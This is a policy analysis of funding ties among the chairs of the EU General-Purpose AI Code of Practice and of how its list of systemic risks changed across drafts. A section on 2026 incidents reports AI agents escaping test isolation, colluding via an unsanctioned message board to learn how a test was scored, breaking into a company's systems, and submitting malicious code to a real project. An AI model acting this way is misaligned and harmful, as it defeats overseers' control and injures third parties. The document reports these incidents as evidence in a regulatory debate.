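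The register documents that KIRA campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, with binding duties on providers to be transparent and to evaluate their models. KIRA then urged the German government to back the December 2023 deal, which contained such duties. The register lists Privitera as one of the people who did this lobbying in person. KIRA continued to lobby while the Code was being drafted. On 17 March 2025, six days after the third draft appeared, it sent the German Chancellery and three ministries a paper calling for a German AI Security Institute, a scientific body that would study AI threats to national security.

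So a search for Open Philanthropy's money flags Anderljung and passes Privitera, although Privitera is the one with a filed record of lobbying for the rules that the Code puts into practice. Anyone worried about intellectual commitment, meaning a settled view on the question the chairs had to decide, would look at the lobbying first. (The view was hardly an eccentric one. By the time Privitera became a vice-chair, the duties he had lobbied for were law.)

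### Marta Ziosi, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Oxford

Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) throughout the drafting. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a four-year grant of £4.25 million (about $5.4 million) to set up a technical programme there, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The programme funds postgraduates, postdocs and visiting faculty who do technical analysis.

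Nothing in the grant record connects this money to Ziosi's salary. Her research was on standards for the most advanced AI, and she had the job at least six months before the award. But the institute may have expected the grant before it was awarded. AIGI (2024) wrote in December 2024 that it expected to fund seven doctoral students a year from the following autumn, and complained that philanthropists were spending too little on the field. An institute negotiating for $5.4 million has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, and a postdoc on a fixed-term contract may share that reason. This creates some pressure, though less than a personal grant would.

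Ziosi's earlier career does not fit well with the idea that she was recruited from a single camp. She wrote her doctorate on algorithmic bias, a core subject of AI ethics, and founded a non-profit called AI for People. RegHorizon's *Marta Ziosi* lists work for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a Montreal centre of AI expertise, the AI policy group The Future Society, and DG CNECT, the part of the European Commission that contains the AI Office. If past employment creates loyalty, at least some of hers would be to the Commission, which appointed her.

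Rajkumar's tie to Oxford began later. AIGI (2025) welcomed him as a visiting fellow in its newsletter of 27 March 2025, when he was already a vice-chair, and his biography there mentioned the Code. The Open Philanthropy award, which can pay for visiting faculty, came the same month. No record shows that the award paid for him or that the fellowship came with any money.

Rajkumar's main income seems to have come from elsewhere. *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, an undated page from Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, says a scholarship from Twitter funded his PhD. Before that he advised the UK's technology secretary and co-founded the country's AI Safety Institute. UKTN (2024) reported his departure from the civil service in early August 2024, about three weeks before applications for the chair posts closed. He had also done his master's degree at Mila, Bengio's institute, and worked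 there as a researcher.

AIGI was also connected to the process in other ways. By December 2024, one of its research affiliates was on secondment to the AI Office, working on general-purpose AI regulation and risk management. In early 2025 the institute gathered experts to discuss risk tiers, the levels of danger at which a developer must take extra precautions, and it said the meeting "drew on, and fed into" the Code. These links are open and fairly ordinary for a policy institute. They also matter more to the text than a grant for doctoral students does, because they brought ideas directly to the people drafting or supervising it.

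### Yoshua Bengio, Mila and LawZero

Bengio's most important tie dates from the last weeks of work on the Code, the final version of which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. On 3 June he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design. Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) reported that he had raised about $30 million and that LawZero already had some 15 staff.

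SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) names Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation associated with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as donors. *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (Zeff, 2025) also names Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. None of the launch coverage breaks down the $30 million by donor, so it does not show how much Open Philanthropy gave. Fortune (2026) reported that the Gates Foundation had joined the backers by January 2026.

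The tie began before LawZero's public launch. LawZero had $30 million and 15 staff on the day it launched, so it must have been raising money and hiring for some time, and at least part of that work very probably overlapped with the drafting. The launch coverage does not say when LawZero became a legal entity or when each donor committed, dates that would show how far back the overlap goes.

Bengio is LawZero's president and scientific director. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported that he planned to give up the scientific directorship of Mila to concentrate on it. This tie is stronger than Ziosi's because the donors paid for an organisation built around his own research. It is not on record whether he draws a salary from it. LawZero's launch statement says the non-profit structure insulates it from "market and government pressures", but makes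 no similar claim about the wishes of philanthropists. The statement lists algorithmic bias first among the dangers LawZero wants to reduce, followed by deliberate misuse and loss of human control, a broader list than critics of the movement might expect.

The ties at Mila are older. Byline Times reported in 2023 that Google had given the institute about four times as much as Open Philanthropy had. How much either has given since has not been checked.

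### The other eight chairs

The Commission's biographies still contain some leads. Alexander Zacherl helped build the technical research team at the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Rajkumar co-founded. Before that he worked at DeepMind, now part of Google, which is a provider under the Act. Schaake sits on several non-profit boards that her biography does not name, and a proper check would start with those. Reuel held a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center alongside her doctorate at Stanford. Samwald's biography describes research on using AI to speed up science and medicine, and on making such systems safe.

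The transparency and copyright chairs were meant to serve as a comparison group, but they would be a poor one even after a full search. Alexander Peukert has spent more than 25 years on copyright law, and Céline Castets-Renard works on platform regulation, privacy and human rights. AI safety funders have little reason to support research on copyright, so if the safety chairs had more of these ties than the copyright chairs, that might only reflect their different fields. AI safety experts who applied unsuccessfully to be chairs would be a better comparison group.

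### How the count changes with the definition

Whether a statement such as "half the safety chairs have effective-altruist ties" is true depends on which ties the speaker includes. The table covers ties to Open Philanthropy that existed at some point during the drafting, starting with the narrowest definition and widening it step by step.

| Definition of a tie | Chairs it adds | Total out of nine |
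|---|---|---|
| A personal grant | None found | 0 |
| A leading post at an organisation whose general costs the funder helped to pay | Anderljung, Bengio | 2 |
| A job at an institute with a grant for any purpose | Ziosi | 3 |
| A visiting fellowship at such an institute | Rajkumar | 4 |
| A paper written with any of these four | Reuel | 5 |

These totals are minimums, since four of the nine still need a proper search. Anderljung belongs in the second row only if Farrell and Emborg are right about his job. The last row is almost meaningless, because a paper with thirty authors connects many people, most of whom have nothing to do with the Code.

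The result depends on the date of the count as much as on the definition. On 30 September 2024, when the Commission named the chairs, LawZero had not launched, the Oxford grant was almost six months away and Rajkumar had not joined AIGI. Only Anderljung's tie to GovAI and the older grant to Mila were clearly in place. A check that day would have missed most of what a check in June 2025 would have found. Ties formed after the appointments cannot explain why the AI Office picked these people. The appointments may even have led to those ties, if a prominent EU post made someone more attractive to an institute or a donor.

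### Did the funders change minds or choose them?

If a chair worries about AI catastrophe and leads an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, the funding may have caused the worry, but it is at least as likely that Open Philanthropy looked for people who were already worried.

The order of events favours the second explanation in Bengio's case. *Introducing LawZero* traces the organisation to a new scientific direction Bengio took in 2023, after he saw how fast private laboratories were advancing. That is his own account, but others noticed the change at the time, and in October 2023 the essay on Schneier on Security already counted him among those who warned of disaster. The donations to LawZero became public about 20 months later. The older grant to Mila fits this order less well, since it came before he changed direction. It seems an unlikely cause, given that Google's larger gifts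 did not lead him to defend Google.

Even if a foundation only selects people and never changes their minds, it can still decide which views have full-time professionals behind them. It pays for posts, doctorates and conferences, and when a government later wants experts on advanced AI, the people with suitable experience are disproportionately those the foundation favoured. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith asked the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether AI safety organisations such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy. Berger answered that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist". He was boasting, but his answer is also the best evidence for the critics' case. It supports the charge of concentration but does not show whether any chair was following a donor's instructions.

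The funder supports work so widely that many qualified people in the field will have some tie to it, which also makes each tie less informative. One page of Open Philanthropy's list of AI risk grants shows 25 awards, with recipients at five universities as well as at think tanks and training programmes. The University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* describes funding from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences for a German researcher who studies deception by AI systems.

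Whether four tied chairs out of nine is surprising depends on what share of qualified candidates had a tie like Anderljung's, Bengio's, Ziosi's or Rajkumar's, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. If half of them did, and the AI Office had picked nine chairs without regard to ties, it would have ended up with four or more tied chairs about 75% of the time. If only one in ten did, the chance would be below 1%. Counting only the ties that existed at appointment would make the result less surprising in either case.

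Money from these funders also doesn't reliably indicate which risks a person cares about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the people who evaluated grants for Tallinn that year. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared the research on AI ethics and AI safety, were two of the evaluators on its "Fairness Track". Readers may want to consider that role when weighing their findings. The fund also gave $170,000 to a Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, according to Longterm Wiki. Treating everyone with a link to Tallinn's money as an advocate for prioritizing catastrophic risk would misclassify such people.

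A $461,069 grant on Open Philanthropy's list deserves more attention from critics than it has had. It went to an organisation called Training for Good for its operating costs and an "EU Tech Policy Fellowship". The fellowship is the nearest European counterpart to those Politico found in Washington, and it is the kind of case AlgorithmWatch asked its readers to imagine. The list does not show where the fellows worked. None of the thirteen chairs' official biographies mentions the programme, so it is relevant to EU policy staffing in general but has no known connection to the Code.

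### Stakes in Anthropic

A separate argument concerns investments. Some early investors in Anthropic, a provider that signed the Code, also fund AI safety. According to the company's announcement of its $124 million funding round in May 2021, Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. All three also back LawZero, either personally or through foundations they finance. If these donors profit when Anthropic does well, they have a financial as well as a philosophical interest in the Code, and critics can make that point without arguing about anyone's beliefs.

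The argument has a real point about the donors but is much weaker about the chairs. An investor's shares would have to influence the investor's donation, then an organisation such as LawZero, then Bengio, and finally some clause that helps Anthropic. The 2021 announcement cannot show what any of these investors still owned during the drafting. The grant lists, biographies and lobby filings don't cover shareholdings, so they neither show nor rule out that a chair owned shares in an AI company.

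It is also unclear what an Anthropic shareholder would have wanted from the Code. An investor might prefer fewer safety duties because they cost money, or stricter ones because Anthropic already tests its models heavily and its rivals would have to catch up. Dario Amodei's support for outside assessment fits the second theory, but the chairs had already cut back that requirement in the second draft.

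Anyone who accepts this reasoning should also apply it to Google, another provider that the Code regulates. Google gave money directly to Mila, and its AI laboratory once employed Zacherl. These links to two of the people who wrote the Code are shorter, since they don't pass through a philanthropist.

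## Evidence from the successive drafts of the risk list

The drafts are better evidence of whether the chairs slanted the text than their funding is, because funding alone does not show what they did. Each draft listed the systemic risks that providers would have to assess, and the chairs added notes on what they had changed. Large-scale discrimination was on the mandatory list in November and December 2024, and the chairs removed it in March 2025. The same nine safety chairs served throughout.

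### Four versions of the list

The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final *Code of Practice* (2025). "Required" means that every provider following the text had to treat the risk as systemic.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
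|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
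| Manipulation | Required, including disinformation | Required if large-scale and harmful | Required if harmful | Required if harmful |
| Discrimination | Required if large-scale and illegal | Required if large-scale and illegal | On a secondary list | Among examples to consider |
| Privacy | Suggested as a further risk | On a secondary list | On a secondary list | Among examples to consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Left as an open question | On a secondary list | On a secondary list | Among examples to consider |
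| Number of required risks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Cutting the list from six required risks to five changed little, because the chairs moved automated AI research (models speeding up the development of further models) into the entry on loss of control. The next cut, to four, removed discrimination from the list.

The secondary list became weaker at the same time. In the second draft, providers would "commit to considering" privacy infringements and sexual abuse images. In the third, the chairs put these risks and discrimination under a heading about "potential consideration". Critics said this made them optional, which is nearly right. A provider still had to select any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, but only if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. In their own note, the chairs described the secondary risks as ones that "providers may choose to assess".

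Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition changed. In November 2024 it covered mass disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. By March 2025 the chairs had narrowed it to distorting people's decisions, particularly over a long exchange with a model. The final version covers attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers, and it mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The mandatory list therefore still includes some harm to rights, and manipulation is the only one of its four entries that fits poorly in the category of catastrophic risk.

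### What providers must do about other risks

The final Code puts the four named risks on every provider's list automatically. To identify others, the provider first compiles the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, sexual abuse images, democratic processes and the environment. It then analyses each risk and keeps those that count as systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

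Suppose a provider finds that its new model rates job applicants lower when their names suggest a particular ethnic background. It has to put discrimination on its starting list. If older and weaker models show the same bias, the provider can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and remove it. It cannot take biological weapons off the list this way. Even a provider with good evidence that its model would be useless for making them has to analyse that risk and justify concluding that it is acceptable.

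Providers must treat a rights risk that passes this filter almost the same way as the four named risks. They must work out how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The main difference is that they must define measurable risk tiers for the named risks but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. Providers must also report serious incidents that infringe EU laws protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved.

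The final text is stronger on discrimination than the third draft but weaker than the second. The chairs also expanded the possible sources of systemic risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The text's effect on discrimination will depend largely on how readily the AI Office accepts a provider's argument that a bias is not specific to advanced models.

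### "Theoretical safety risks"

Rights groups had objected to the list before the chairs removed discrimination from it. CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels organisation that defends human rights in technology policy, argued that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over violations researchers had already documented.

For weapons and cyberattacks, CDT Europe wanted evidence of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and found little. It considered loss of control too vague to evaluate. Discrimination came last of the six risks and counted only if it was both large-scale and illegal. CDT Europe opposed both conditions because discrimination against a small minority might never qualify as large-scale, and because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to AI models. The order also mattered because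 providers with few staff might start at the top.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, raised a similar worry about the same draft in its paper *EU AI Act*. It expected that work on some of the listed categories would leave too few resources for risks with better evidence.

In the first draft's principles, the chairs called for stricter measures for more significant risks and for "uncertain risks of severe harm". In the second draft, they added a reference to the precautionary principle, which holds in EU law that incomplete scientific evidence is no reason to ignore a serious risk.

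CDT Europe and the chairs both accepted that risk combines probability and severity, as the Act defines it. They disagreed, as AlgorithmWatch and the longtermists do, about how far to trust a probability that nobody can measure. CDT Europe wanted the list to favour harms that researchers can test for, such as bias in hiring, while the chairs were willing to act on more uncertain estimates. Effective altruists often reason as the chairs did, but so does anyone who regulates rare disasters, and this reasoning doesn't require any special concern for future generations.

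The second draft partly accommodated CDT Europe. The chairs moved discrimination above loss of control and added privacy and sexual abuse images to the secondary list. But they kept both conditions on discrimination and excluded intentional misuse from that category.

### The reasons for removing discrimination

The chairs explained the March 2025 change in notes within the third draft, and in an explainer and FAQs on a website run by vice-chair Alexander Zacherl. In the notes they called the omitted risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which covers dominant digital companies).

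CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) went through these laws and found gaps in all of them:

- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.
- Data protection law covers privacy, but regulators still decide case by case whether a given model falls under it.
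- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems bind the business that builds the system, which may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model.

The chairs claimed only that other laws were a better fit. The most convincing part of the case against the third draft is that a company that sells access to a model, but runs neither a large platform nor a high-risk system, would escape most of the duties the chairs had in mind.

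The notes also gave a legal reason: the chairs had narrowed the list to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a phrase from the Act's definition of systemic risk. CDT replied that some risks to rights meet even this test, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This finding shows that the risk can grow with capability, but not that it is specific to the most capable models. The final Code treats specificity as essential and growth with capability as only a contributing factor.

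The third reason came from the explainer. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from 16 organisations and individuals, quotes the chairs' wish to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories answered that only one of the company safety frameworks cited in the explainer meaningfully tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse. If the chairs modelled the list on existing company practice, it would leave out the risks that companies had neglected.

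The joint letter's signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, as well as the AI policy groups Pour Demain and The Future Society, so the letter does not fit a simple division between a safety camp and a rights camp.

Hugging Face criticised the same list for a different reason. In *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the third draft, the company accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable but rejected the other three entries as mandatory risks. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models, and saw no convincing evidence that the most advanced models play a major part in online misinformation. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario". It argued that small and open developers would have no accepted scientific method for proving that they had dealt with such risks, while large companies could afford to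 produce tests that looked relevant.

The chairs expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to Hugging Face's account of the FAQs, and cited research to support their concern about loss of control, the most contested risk. Hugging Face doubted the estimate, arguing that small teams were already building highly capable models. It also argued that most of the cited research came from companies that benefit when their models look powerful.

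### The Act's negotiators and Recital 110

On 25 March 2025 the news service MLex reported on a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen from the people who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the Council's Spanish presidency. The signatories said they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. Marietje Schaake answered the letter in Fortune.

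The negotiators accused the chairs of confusing two questions: whether a model falls under the rules for systemic risk, which can depend on its capabilities or its reach, and which risks its provider must then assess. They argued that high-impact capabilities help to determine only whether a model is covered, and that the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk, including risks to rights. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) supported the letter in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* and argued that such risks can arise just because very many people use a model.

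These critics overlap. Laura Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT Europe, and David Evan Harris also signed the joint letter, so the critics' agreement counts for less than the number of documents suggests. But they include people who know what the negotiators intended, such as Laura Caroli, who helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer.

The restriction to high-impact capabilities comes from the Act's own definition, not from the chairs, although the wording does not quite match what the negotiators intended. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* identifies two possible readings of the definition, which differ on where a risk must come from and how far its effects on the EU market must extend. CSET also calls the Act "relatively vague" about how providers should meet its requirements.

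Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, lists problems of control over models; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; offensive cyber capabilities; and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. The recital therefore does not settle the matter for either side, since anyone who considers loss of control a fantasy, or discrimination outside the meaning of systemic risk, has to explain why the legislators included it.

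According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the G7 Hiroshima process's code of conduct for AI developers. The combination of catastrophic risks and risks to rights therefore predates the chairs' appointment. A critic could still ask who influenced the G7, but that would be an accusation against people other than the chairs.

### Why the list changed under the same chairs

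The chairs seem to have included discrimination in the first draft because they began with the legislators' list of risks in Recital 110. All six required risks in the draft have close counterparts in the recital, and the entry on discrimination ends with "individuals, communities, or societies", almost exactly the recital's phrase.

The removal of discrimination from the list is harder to explain, because neither the Act nor the safety chairs had changed. The chairs changed their minds about including it in the less than twelve weeks between the second and third drafts. The three most likely influences are their outlook, pressure from providers and the wording of the Act, and each would have left different evidence in the drafts.

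#### The chairs' outlook

Catastrophic risks appear in every draft, as one would expect if the safety chairs cared mainly about catastrophe, but Recital 110 would have put them there anyway. Chairs with that outlook might also have left discrimination out from the start, or at least resisted restoring any duty to consider it, but these chairs did neither. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio oversaw, describes biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual abuse images as well-established harms of general-purpose AI, so he probably does not dismiss them.

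Some of the evidence favours this explanation. In the third draft, the chairs strengthened a safety duty that many companies opposed, which requires providers to get an outside assessment before release. The chairs had cut this duty back in the second draft, and CDT welcomed the stronger version. The third draft also dropped a rights risk. The final Code keeps the duty, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that search for qualified evaluators and find none.

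The safety chairs' statement on the final Code is more direct evidence. They urged the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had finished drafting by then and no longer had to make concessions to providers, so this narrow reading was probably their real view. They cited the Act's definition and the danger that rules meant for a handful of models would soon cover hundreds. Their position is an intellectual commitment about what the law should target, but not one held only by effective altruists.

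The phrase "non-human welfare" is a more specific possible trace of the movement. It is absent from the first draft and from Recital 110, but appears among the secondary risks in the second and third drafts and among the final Code's examples. Animal welfare is a familiar cause in effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy funds it. But many people with no connection to the movement also support it, and the drafts do not show who proposed the phrase. The phrase was never on the mandatory list, so it is a minor curiosity rather than evidence of capture.

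At least one revision brought the wording closer to that of the Act. The first draft's principles included support for "the AI safety ecosystem". In the second draft, the chairs changed this to an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI".

#### Pressure from providers

Pressure from companies would explain the timing better. Meta had refused to sign the Code the month before the third draft, and a Code without signatories would achieve little. The third draft also lightened many duties unrelated to rights. The chairs dropped numerical performance indicators and the requirement to re-evaluate models every six months. They also replaced the general expectation that providers would publish their safety frameworks and model reports with a requirement to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce a risk.

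The rights groups themselves blamed pressure from companies. They had the most reason to be angry about the removal of discrimination, and some had taken part in the drafting. The joint letter's signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" to win signatures, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw a process "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". None of the CDT papers, the joint letter, the negotiators' letter, Hugging Face's March comments or the Lazaro Cabrera article mentions effective altruism.

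A 2026 study in *Internet Policy Review* suggests a similar conclusion. It compares the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI with the Act and the Code, and warns of capture by large technology companies. Comparing texts can reveal a change in priorities, but showing who caused it requires other evidence.

If the chairs wanted large companies to sign, it made sense to keep the risks those companies already tested for. The explainer's appeal to existing frameworks supports this reading. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's four risks with five companies' frameworks, but it uses versions from April to September 2025, so any resemblance could be partly due to companies adapting to the Code. The frameworks the explainer cites are better evidence because they predate the third draft.

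Still, the pressure theory does not explain why the chairs strengthened outside assessment, and it is hard to reconcile with their notes. The chairs credited stakeholder feedback when they restored the name "loss of control" and when they made risk tiers optional for secondary risks. For the removal of discrimination, they cited only the legal reason and the existence of other laws. The drafts do not record a concession, though the chairs may have preferred not to advertise one.

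The influence of company frameworks is also hard to separate from that of the chairs' outlook. Both may draw on the same AI safety research, in which case a list that suits large companies would look much like one that suits effective altruists, and either could leave out discrimination.

#### The wording of the Act

The legal explanation has the best documentary support. In the first draft, the chairs asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. In the second, they published their own criteria, beginning with the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI Office added a box to that draft warning that systemic risk had to be interpreted uniformly for all providers, including those that did not sign the code, and that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. By the third draft, the chairs were using the legal definition to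 justify a shorter list. They seem to have paid closer attention to the legal text as the deadline approached.

But the second draft also contains the best evidence against a purely legal explanation. The chairs wrote that they had used the specificity criterion to choose the risks on that list, which included discrimination. So they thought discrimination met the criterion in December 2024 but had changed their minds by March 2025. The wording of the Act allowed this change but cannot explain its timing.

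The chairs also may not have applied the test evenly. They kept manipulation on the list although Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that the most advanced models were a major cause of online misinformation. If discrimination fails the test because weaker models are biased too, manipulation should pass only if there is some evidence that stronger models are distinctly better at it. The chairs may have had such evidence, but they do not give it in their notes on the list.

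A combination of the three explanations fits the drafts best. The chairs had a reason to shorten the list in early 2025 because they needed to simplify the Code and attract signatories. The definition of systemic risk gave them a defensible ground for removing discrimination from it. Their outlook may have affected which risk seemed easiest to give up. This is the only influence of effective altruism that the drafts leave open, and they do not show that it occurred. The best places to look for evidence on this would be the 336 submissions on the second draft and any legal advice the AI Office gave before March 2025.

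After the letters of March 2025, the chairs partly reversed the change. They made fundamental rights one of the five types of risk that every provider must consider, but kept the mandatory list at four. The timing suggests that the critics had some effect, which would be unlikely if the chairs had fixed the outcome in advance.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, 16 months after Hugging Face's remark about science fiction, AI agents broke into the company's systems. OpenAI was testing the agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) on cybersecurity problems at the time. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how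 the test was scored.

Anthropic described four break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so the incidents were partly a human mistake. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

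*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, examines another case, in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. A mistaken belief that nobody could be hurt therefore does not fully explain the behaviour.

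The final Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The agents at OpenAI got around the isolation meant to contain them and worked together in unauthorised ways, so OpenAI had failed to direct them reliably. This is much less serious than a model that nobody can switch off, let alone human extinction, but it is enough to reject the claim that loss of control has no plausible path to real harm. CDT Europe's doubts in 2024 about the added danger from cyber offence also look mistaken in hindsight.

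Hugging Face's practical objection, that developers lack accepted methods for proving they have managed the risk of loss of control, holds up better. Several of the 2026 incidents began during safety or security tests, which suggests that even the best-resourced companies and institutes have not solved this problem. The break-ins also do not make discrimination less common or less serious, so they do not justify dropping it.

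These incidents also cannot be the reason loss of control is on the list, because the chairs included it in November 2024, before any of them had happened. Recital 110 already mentioned problems of control by then. The incidents are evidence about the danger, but the chairs' motives have to be judged on what they knew and did during the drafting.

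## Evidence from the drafting process: who could change the text

The chairs wrote the Code, but others limited what they could write. The AI Office drew up a list of risks before it appointed anyone, officials reviewed each draft before the public saw it, and the Commission and the AI Board had to accept the final text. The companies that would have to follow the Code also had much easier access to the chairs than other participants did. There is far less evidence about what safety organisations achieved.

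### What the chairs could decide

Shortly before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer predicted in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that the chairs would have a lot of influence as "de facto pen holders". Zenner had worked on the AI Act negotiations for a member of the European Parliament, and Kutterer was a consultant who also advised SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. They expected AI companies to "still dominate the drafting process" because of their extra workshops, but did not explain how companies could do this if the chairs were writing the text.

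The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) described a more modest job for the chairs, which was mainly to synthesise other people's submissions. The final Code was supposed to reflect these "as far as possible" while putting the law into effect. But longtermist groups wanted compulsory outside assessment and most companies did not, so no synthesis could satisfy both. Unlike the committees that write European technical standards, the chairs did not need a consensus, so they could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and they sometimes did.

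In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers objected that academics, many with no legal or standards experience, were leading the work without procedural rules. He added that he was not criticising the chairs' expertise or their willingness to consider different views. The article goes too far in claiming that the European Parliament had no input. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs presented their work to national experts, the AI Board and a parliamentary working group within a fortnight in late 2024, though presenting the work to these bodies did not in itself give them oversight of it.

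The AI Office had planned to have one chair coordinate all four working groups but never appointed one. Nine people therefore shared responsibility for the Safety and Security chapter. A critic who thinks one chair slanted it has to explain why the other eight accepted the slant, which is easier to explain if they already shared that chair's views.

Other people could influence the chairs in several ways:

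| Channel | Who could use it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, July to September 2024 | Anyone with relevant expertise | More than 400 written submissions before the first draft |
| Feedback on each draft | All participants | Written forms, 354 of them on the first draft |
| Working group meetings | All participants | Large online meetings with few speakers |
| Provider workshops | Companies that develop general-purpose models | Direct discussion with the chairs |
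| Bilateral meetings | Anyone a chair agreed to meet | Private conversation |
| Review before publication | AI Office and other Commission departments | Comments on unpublished drafts |

### The AI Office's list of risks

The AI Office's call for participants said that Working Group 2 would work out the list of risks "based on a proposal by the AI Office". The Office published a list in its consultation questionnaire on 30 July 2024, two months before it named the chairs. A completed copy, Homo Digitalis' *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), shows that it had seven named entries:

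- harmful bias and discrimination
- misinformation and harm to privacy
- major accidents
- loss of control
- disinformation
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence

The Office said it had taken the risks in its questionnaire from Recital 110 and international approaches. The questionnaire's entry on loss of control included models that train other models, which the chairs made a separate risk in their first draft. All six required risks in that draft therefore had a counterpart in the questionnaire. The chairs' main changes at this stage were to leave major accidents and privacy off the required list.

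This is strong evidence against the idea that the chairs introduced the topic of loss of control into the process. The questionnaire also included questions about independent external evaluators, which longtermist groups later wanted to make compulsory, and about "safety cases", structured arguments that a model stays below a maximum level of risk. Both ideas were under discussion before any chair could influence the process.

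A critic could respond by accusing the officials who wrote the questionnaire, but that would be a separate claim about the AI Office, and Recital 110 already contained most of the list.

The argument over fundamental rights also began before the appointments. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, asked the AI Office for a more prominent category covering all fundamental rights, not just privacy and non-discrimination. It also wanted the Code to refer to "infringement" of rights instead of harm, because people affected by a model rarely have the documents or expertise to prove that its design harmed them.

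The questionnaire cannot explain the later removal of discrimination, since discrimination was the first entry on the Office's list.

### The Commission's part in the drafts

The AI Office claimed "a pivotal role throughout the process" on the European Commission's web page about the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The page describes this role as facilitating, coordinating and documenting. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, a profile of the copyright co-chair Alexander Peukert, suggests a stronger role, saying the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated". It reports that no draft was published without prior coordination with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback, and attributes the Code's two-month delay mainly to this coordination.

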